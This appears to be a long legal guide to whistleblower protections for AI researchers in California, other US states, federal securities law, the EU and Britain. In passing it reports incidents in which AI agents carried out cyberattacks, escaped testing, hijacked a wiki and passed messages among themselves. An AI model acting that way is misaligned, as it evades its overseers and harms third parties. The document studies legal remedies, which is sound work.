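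SB 53's whistleblower rules also apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models (broadly trained models that can do many tasks), including those too small to count as frontier models. Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53's section on retaliation has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee whose report has to include some technical detail has a better claim under SB 53 than under the older law.

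### Proving retaliation, and what a win is worth

An employee suing under SB 53 must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. California uses the same two steps for section 1102.5 claims.

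Suppose a company fires an evaluator three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, saying she shared a planning document with an outsider. She finds a message in which her manager calls her "the one who went to the state". The message probably shows that her report contributed to her firing. The company can still win if its records show that it fired everyone else who shared such documents, but not if it only warned two colleagues for doing so. These rules would have helped in disputes like the ones at OpenAI, where the company gave a different reason for each dismissal.

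A lawsuit can take years, but a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order much sooner. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force while the company appeals, though the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. For a foreign researcher with 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, a quick order reinstating her could help more than damages three years later.

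The financial remedies are weaker. A company that violates section 1102.5 owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, about 0.3% of the $3 million in unvested shares that a well-paid researcher might lose. The employee can also recover actual damages, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). These could include the shares if she can prove that she lost them because of the dismissal. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million don't apply to retaliation.

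Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not mentioning back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects companies to litigate over what a winning employee can recover. She also notes that SB 53, unlike Grassley's federal bill, doesn't override arbitration agreements. But SB 53 leaves other remedies intact, and California courts have long let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. A good lawyer would probably bring that claim alongside the statutory ones.

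### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, so some of the people most likely to discover a capability jump aren't employees. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

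Workers supplied by a staffing agency can also argue that the business using them counts as their employer. Section 1102.5 covers certain "client employers", broadly businesses that use a labour contractor's workers in their usual line of work. A developer that gets its testers from an agency may therefore be liable for retaliating against one who reports a violation of law. The argument is weaker for staff of an independent organisation that tests models under its own direction.

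Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger that breaks no law, and could end the contract of an evaluator who objects too strongly. This omission is the hardest in SB 53 to defend, because evaluators see the test results and usually own no shares in the company.

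### Whether Congress is a "federal authority"

SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. A company could argue that an authority is a body with power to enforce the law, which a single senator lacks. An employee could reply that the legislature chose a broader word than "agency" and instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. Until a court settles the question, it is safer to report to the Attorney General or a federal agency, and to approach Congress only after a lawyer has found another law that protects the disclosure.

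Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code can protect a researcher who tells Congress about a suspected violation of law, because it covers people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee holding a hearing on AI safety seems to fit that description, but a private chat with a congressman's aide fits it less clearly. If the researcher suspects fraud at a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley expressly covers reports to any member or committee of Congress.

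Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the country's. It almost certainly means California's, because other parts of SB 53 require that office to report on what covered employees disclose. The distinction makes little practical difference, since SB 53 also covers disclosures to federal authorities, which include the U.S. Attorney General.

### New York and Illinois

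Since January 2022, New York's Labor Law 740 has protected employees who report dangerous activity by their employer, even if the activity is legal. The employee need only reasonably believe that the activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough. Former employees and individual contractors are also protected. The law's list of public bodies includes Congress, which avoids the uncertainty about SB 53's wording.

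An employee in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a warning would lead to evidence being destroyed or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception often fits a capability jump, because executives usually see the test results before anyone considers reporting them. She has two years to sue and can ask for a jury.

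According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Illinois is now another exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who tells a government agency about an activity that she believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable belief because it depends on her sincerity. The state's attorney general can also sue an employer that retaliates.

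A researcher generally can't choose whichever of these laws protects her most. Each state's law protects people who work there, so an evaluator in San Francisco doesn't gain New York's protection just because her company also has an office in Manhattan. Two colleagues in different states who send the same warning may therefore have very different legal claims if the company fires them.

### Reporting fraud to the SEC

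Unlike any of the state laws, the Dodd-Frank Act offers a reward. If a whistleblower's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays her between 10% and 30% of the money collected. On a $50 million penalty, she would get between $5 million and $15 million, which could replace even a frontier researcher's equity. She can report anonymously if a lawyer submits the information for her. The SEC generally doesn't pay rewards to people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, though there are exceptions. An AI safety officer may want advice on whether that description fits her job.

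Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she has already reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. Under the SEC's current rules, the report must be in writing, so a phone call to an investigator isn't enough.

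The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of the complaint. She has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that she doesn't have to prove that the company intended to retaliate. The Act also protects some employees of a listed company's contractors, including some who work for outside evaluators.

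Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and now Anthropic are listed, while OpenAI was still preparing to go public in August 2026. Staff at OpenAI and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, can check in the SEC's public database whether their company files the reports that bring it under the Act. Dodd-Frank matters more at a private company, because the law against securities fraud applies to any company that sells shares, even one that sells them only to venture capitalists.

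### When a hidden capability jump misleads investors

A company doesn't commit fraud just by keeping a test result secret. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence. They need a statement that was false, or misleading because it left something out. The missing fact must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

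A researcher should therefore compare what she knows with what the company has told investors. Suppose the company says in its annual report that it puts safeguards in place before using any model internally, but she knows that a new model has been writing the company's code for a month without them. The statement is false, and investors might well care, because an attack by that model could bring lawsuits and a ban. If the annual report makes no claim about internal use, her case is much weaker.

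Companies can also mislead investors by describing an existing problem as a future possibility. Facebook warned investors that someone could misuse its users' data when, according to its shareholders, it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed the shareholders' suit over those warnings to proceed, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding it. An AI company might mislead investors in the same way by warning that its models "may one day" evade human control when a model has already done so in a test. A court would still ask whether the incident was serious enough to matter to investors.

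A capability jump may also be good news for shareholders, since a stronger model can earn more money. If a company buys back shares from its employees while hiding a breakthrough, the employees who sold too cheaply may be victims. The researcher also has to be careful with her own shares, because selling them on the basis of an undisclosed test result could be insider trading, and an investigation into her trades would undermine her report.

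The SEC has no responsibility for AI safety. It can punish a company for lying about a dangerous model, but once the company tells investors the truth, the SEC cannot stop it from using the model.

### What each recipient can do

California's Attorney General is usually the best recipient for a report from a covered employee in the state. The office can demand documents, and only it can sue for the fines in SB 53. It also runs the state's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees may use. If a danger involves no violation of law, the office has no clear mandate to intervene, but SB 53 allows it to pass the report to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

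Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both criticise SB 53 for not requiring the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or to keep a whistleblower's name from the company. The act does exempt covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so journalists and rivals can't get them through a records request. A researcher who wants more protection can have her lawyer negotiate it before giving her name.

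The office may not have enough technical staff to judge what it receives. Ganz and Koch report that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people responded, and the respondents may not be typical. A researcher can reduce the problem by writing for a lawyer who has never read a model evaluation and by naming the records that an outside expert should examine.

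The Office of Emergency Services receives critical safety incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risk, so it can check a researcher's account against what her company has told it. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to the office, but SB 53 doesn't protect reports to it about dangers that break no law, so an employee who reports only a danger may have no protection. She can solve this by sending the report to the Attorney General, who can pass it on to the office. The office has begun to acquire some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the study of SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, has since joined it.

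The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably has the most relevant technical knowledge of any civilian federal body. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A researcher could reasonably tell the center that a company had given it a weaker version of a model to test than the one the company's own staff use. The center is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53 because it is a federal agency. But it can't fine developers or order them to stop, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

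Members of Congress can question executives in public, and committees can subpoena documents and testimony, though an individual member can only request them. Congress can also change the law, which no agency can do. But it is a poor place to take a dangerous technical secret, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in debate, and a researcher could do little to enforce an aide's promise of confidentiality.

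Figures on whistleblowing to US authorities exist mainly for the SEC. In its 2024 financial year, it paid more than $255 million in awards and received roughly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. In early December 2026, California had no comparable count of reports about AI. Its Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027, and its Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents.

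### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The federal bill would give AI workers in every state the same basic protection. It would cover two kinds of disclosure by current and former employees and independent contractors.

- An *AI security vulnerability* is a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at or beyond the state of the art.
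- An *AI violation* is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A worker would only need to reasonably believe that what she reported was one of these. She could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company who could deal with the problem. A missing safeguard against theft would count even if nobody had stolen anything, a large improvement on SB 53 for security researchers.

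The definition covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If an evaluator finds that a model can help make a virus and calls a regulator an hour later, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she had first asked for a specific safeguard and been refused, or if she could show that the company had already decided to go ahead without it.

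The phrase "substantial and specific" danger comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak, so judges would have some precedents to follow. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. She would have had to connect a break-in at a software platform with mass casualties or $1 billion in damage under SB 53, while under Grassley's bill she could have argued that agents able to break into other companies' systems endangered public safety or national security.

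A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be much the same as in California. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and her legal costs. If her salary was $400,000 and the case lasted two years, the doubled pay would come to $1.6 million. Lost equity could be worth far more, but the bill doesn't specify whether it counts as pay.

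Under the bill, a worker would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could sue. The complaint procedures come from an airline safety law that sets a 90-day deadline. The bill would give her up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the key facts, but if she waited a year to complain, she would probably have no case.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration or mediation first. That would protect her from the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI once used, at least for reports to the government. It might not protect her if she disclosed trade secrets. The bill covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it wouldn't change the federal trade-secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. A company could therefore argue that disclosing a trade secret to report a lawful danger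 was itself unlawful.

### The defence bill and the rival proposals

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the bill, which it described as the product of the version the committee approved on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. An amendment proposed on the Senate floor wouldn't automatically be part of either, so the negotiators would have had to add it. The committee's announcement didn't mention the amendment, so it isn't enough to establish whether they did.

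The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on that date, so even a provision that survived the negotiations would have protected nobody until Congress passed the bill and the president signed it. A researcher's lawyer should check whether the amendment is in the final Act and when it takes effect, and should not confuse it with another proposal for the same defence bill. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with provisions for protected disclosures. That programme would do little for someone at a private company who is worried about the company's unreleased model.

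The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, includes a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues say it has, "to an extent", the features they want, including a reasonable-belief test, protection for reports inside and outside the company, and a ban on arbitration clauses signed before a dispute. They still rank Grassley's bill first, mainly because it covers dangers that no law forbids.

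Other bills would do more to change who receives a report. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. In December 2026, the news site Transformer compared that bill with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which by itself wouldn't cover a model that stays inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so a researcher could show one of them a test result without taking a file out of the building.

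A regulator with those powers would solve a problem that Grassley's bill doesn't address, because protecting a report does little good if the recipient can't act on it. Congress would still need to protect employees, who might otherwise be too frightened to report. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the protections in California, New York and Illinois would remain.

### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

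An earlier version of SB 53 protected any employee who reported a critical risk, according to a California Legislature analysis. Later amendments limited the protection to covered employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics thought the late changes had weakened the safeguards they wanted. A California Assembly analysis lists other changes, including the removal of independent audits and new exemptions from the definition of catastrophic risk.

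The narrower version can reasonably be defended. People responsible for safety incidents are more likely to understand a test result than a salesperson who heard about it secondhand, so their reports should contain fewer mistakes. An Attorney General with few AI specialists could miss an urgent warning among hundreds of weak ones, and the SEC's two prolific tipsters show that even a few people can overwhelm an office. Section 1102.5 still protects other employees if they report a breach of SB 53.

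But narrowing the law only lets the company fire the salesperson for sending a report. It doesn't stop her from sending one, so a good triage system would do more to protect the Attorney General's time. Under the limit, someone whose job description is unclear also has to guess whether she is covered before she speaks, and may find out only when a court decides her retaliation claim.

The high threshold for harm is harder to justify than the limit on who can report. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, a risk of 49 deaths would fall outside SB 53 even if the company were doing nothing about it. No evaluator can predict the casualties from a new model that precisely, and the threshold will mostly discourage careful people, because they are the most likely to notice that they can't prove a risk meets it. California could adopt New York's wording for danger reports and keep the higher threshold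 for the duties it places on companies. An unnecessary confidential report takes up some of an official's time, but a new safety duty may require a company to change how it builds its models.

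## Reporting in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A researcher in Dublin or London who reports a danger may have quite different rights from a colleague in San Francisco working on the same model. European Union law protects more kinds of people than SB 53 does and makes retaliation easier to prove, but only if the report concerns a breach of EU law. British law can protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law, though Britain has no AI regulator to receive it.

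### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report are protected too, which matters to a researcher whose partner works for the same company. The directive would usually protect an outside evaluator, whom SB 53 leaves out.

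The researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. An act that defeats the purpose of an EU rule also counts as a breach, even if it complies with the rule's wording.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The Directive encourages people to use this channel if it would work and they don't fear retaliation, but they can go straight to a public authority. The company or authority normally has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. Feedback only means telling the researcher what it has done or plans to do, so a company can meet the deadline while the model stays in use.

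If the researcher sues over retaliation, she must show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation for the report, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. In California she would first have to show that her report had probably contributed to the harm. If a company fired an evaluator three weeks after she wrote to a regulator, and she had no incriminating message from her manager, the company would have to justify the dismissal in Dublin, whereas her case would be hard to win in San Francisco.

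The Directive's main weakness is its scope. As eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains, it applies only in specific areas of EU law. It does not protect a researcher who reports that a model is dangerous but has no reason to think the company is breaching an EU rule.

### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. The article is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the protection against retaliation has covered these reports since 2 August 2026. To be protected, anyone who reported earlier had to show that their concern fell within an area the Directive already covered, such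 as product safety.

The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in updating their national laws. An employee generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has implemented it. But Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so she could argue that she doesn't have to wait. She would be safer checking the national law before she reports than relying on that argument after she is dismissed.

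The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a dedicated reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous even while answering the office's questions through a secure inbox. The tool encrypts their reports. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives deadlines of 7 and 14 working days for the first responses and three to six months for feedback.

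Those deadlines are too long when a model will go into use within days. The Commission's page has no figures on how many people have used the tool or what happened after they reported.

The office also has a complaints tool, which a researcher could easily choose by mistake. Anyone can use it, but it doesn't accept anonymous complaints, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Which duties a hidden jump could breach

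The AI Act places its strictest model rules on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that they will.

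A capability jump can make an old risk assessment wrong. If a provider's assessment assumes that its model can't attack hospital networks, and a new snapshot can, the provider may be breaching Article 55 if it keeps relying on that assessment. Security that was adequate for the earlier model may also be too weak for one that foreign governments would try much harder to steal.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into specific commitments that companies can choose to sign. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have accepted its safety chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A company that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the law,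 but it must show that it complies in some other way.

Two commitments matter most before release. Signatories assess a model's risks throughout its life, and they go ahead with developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Commission says that life begins with the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. An evaluator who learns that this report will leave out her worst result can contact the office before release, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen.

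The code also says that one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks. This wording covers reports of risks even when no law has been broken. However, it is only an indicator in a voluntary code, so an employee would struggle to base a lawsuit on it.

The code sets short deadlines for incident reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It's less clear which deadline applies to an incident without obvious damage. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, passing messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers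 discovered this, and that the Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI had filed its report. The company's leaders had known for weeks before they disclosed it publicly. An employee with a dated record of when they found out could help the AI Office decide whether the delay was "undue".

### Whether the AI Act covers an internal model

All these duties apply only if the Act covers the model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's 2026 revision of the Act kept this second exemption.

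Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, makes the most detailed argument that the Act can still apply to a model with no customers. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union, for example by giving staff in Dublin an internal coding agent. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a company that builds its own general-purpose model into such a system has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models would apply. Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Pistillo works, therefore reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

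The same recital supports a good counterargument, because it excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential for a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. A model that only schedules meetings would therefore fall outside the Act. One that writes the code for the company's next chatbot probably wouldn't, although the company could dispute what "essential" means. Pistillo himself treats the whole question as open.

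He reads the scientific research exemption narrowly, using EU chemicals law as a guide. That law separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. A small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception resembles the first, while a powerful model that helps build its commercial successor looks much more like the second. The comparison is sensible, but the Act doesn't define scientific research, and a court could prefer the broader meaning in EU data protection law, which includes privately funded research.

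If only staff in San Francisco use the model, the company can also argue that nothing has entered service in the Union. Pistillo replies that the Act still applies if people in the Union use an AI system's output, as engineers in Dublin might when they work on code that the model wrote in California.

This uncertainty is less of a problem for a whistleblower than for the AI Office, which can give a company orders only if the Act applies. The whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within the law. A published legal argument and support from the Commission would help her show that she had them, even if a judge later decided that the model was exempt. Her grounds are much stronger once staff are using the model in their ordinary work than while it is still in a sealed test.

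### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The cyberattacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 were the first real test of these provisions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concluded that the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules because the main model was unreleased and OpenAI was testing it. He called the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

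The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model's use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient.

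Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can go further. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

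The Commission had not settled the matter by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January, though a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the plans thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory would help researchers more than the official's, because it concerns what a company should have done before a model got out.

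If the official's position prevails, the AI Office could act on an escape but not on a warning that a test environment is weak. A researcher who sends that warning may still be protected, but she can't expect the office to stop the test.

She has a stronger case if the company has already received a formal request and she knows that its reply leaves something out. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the safety rules. If she tells the office that the company withheld a log, she is reporting a possible breach in the reply itself. Whether the Act covers the model then matters less, though the company might still argue that the office had no right to ask.

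### Trade secrets and public disclosure in EU law

Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, a person who meets the Directive's conditions incurs no liability for disclosing a trade secret, and the disclosure counts as lawful under the EU's trade-secret rules. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing an unpublished training method would rarely meet that condition if describing the missing safeguard was enough to reveal the breach. The Directive doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

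The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 contains a wider exception. Article 5(b) requires courts to reject a company's trade-secret claim if the defendant revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The misconduct needn't be illegal, and the exception doesn't limit who may receive the secret, whereas the American immunity covers only confidential disclosures to officials and attorneys about suspected violations of law. A researcher who reveals that executives hid a dangerous result from their own board could rely on Article 5(b) even if the executives broke no law. The company would have a stronger defense if it had told everyone the truth and taken the risk openly, since a danger isn't always misconduct. The exception also defeats only the trade-secret claim and doesn't stop the company from firing her.

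The Whistleblower Directive protects some disclosures to the public as well. Article 15 requires one of the following:

1. she has reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline;
2. she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage; or
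3. she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The second condition suits a capability jump best, because the researcher doesn't have to wait three months for an authority's reply. But she still needs a breach of EU law, so the dispute over internal models also matters when she goes to the press. Member states can give press sources more protection than this.

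### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the EU before the Whistleblower Directive's deadline and relies on its own older law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". A researcher in London can therefore report a dangerous model without identifying a law that the company has broken, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths.

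The word "likely" could cause trouble, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it meant more probable than not. A company could argue that a 2% chance of a disaster falls far short. The researcher's best reply is that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and someone can be in danger without probably being harmed. For example, a person who lives beside a badly run nuclear plant is in danger even if the plant will probably never melt down. That seems the better reading, but the researcher would be wise to explain how the harm could happen and whom it could affect.

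The protection covers employees and many agency workers and contractors, but usually not job applicants or the genuinely self-employed. An employee can claim from her first day at work. If a tribunal finds that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, it can award compensation with no upper limit, which matters to someone who has lost valuable shares. She can also ask for an order continuing her pay until the hearing, but she must apply within seven days of the dismissal.

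A term in any agreement between a researcher and her employer is void if it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. A British version of OpenAI's old exit agreement couldn't lawfully prevent such a disclosure, even if she had signed it and taken the money. The rest of the agreement could remain valid, so she might not be free to discuss everything else.

A researcher's legal protection depends on whom she tells. It is easiest to get if she tells her employer, or a lawyer while getting legal advice. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on a government list, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its responsibilities and that her information is substantially true.

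No body on that list is responsible for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has the right expertise but isn't a regulator and has no entry of its own. The Information Commissioner can take a report about personal data. The Health and Safety Executive deals with some dangers that work creates for the public. A report about a model that could attack hospitals might fit that category, though the Executive would be an odd choice because its inspectors usually deal with factories. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for matters that someone else on the list covers. Ministers can amend the list without a new Act of Parliament, so her lawyer should check the latest version.

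The conditions for telling anyone else are strict. The researcher must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her for telling it or a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer will hide or destroy evidence if she tells it; or
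- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person much the same thing.

The three further conditions do not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A real risk of mass deaths ought to qualify, but a tribunal will still ask whether her choice of recipient was reasonable. The lack of an AI regulator may help her, since nobody can blame her for bypassing one.

English courts can also allow a disclosure of confidential information when it is in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. Although the company had done nothing wrong, the Court of Appeal lifted an order against publication because an inaccurate machine could lead to wrongful convictions. An unreliable safety test for a powerful AI model raises a similar concern.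 But the courts weigh each case on its facts, and disclosing documents that would help an attacker would count heavily against a researcher.

UK reforms have so far done little for AI researchers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers can report, but it created no channel for concerns about AI. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower through private members' bills, which seldom become law without government support. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons would be much quicker. Researchers could then report to a competent body, though the institute would still need powers to act on their reports.

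### Which law protects someone who works across borders

A Californian company usually can't remove these rights by writing Californian law into a contract. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, an employee keeps the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works, whatever law the contract names. British employment law also protects people who ordinarily work in Britain. A researcher in Dublin or London can normally bring her claim there, even if she once agreed to take disputes to California. Someone on a short posting generally remains under the law of the country she was posted from.

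Irish law protects the Dublin researcher more than the Directive requires. The Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to any individual's health or safety, so her report can qualify even if the AI Act doesn't apply to the model. If the company dismisses her for reporting, she can receive up to five years' pay. On a salary of €300,000, that is at most €1.5 million, which may be less than her shares were worth.

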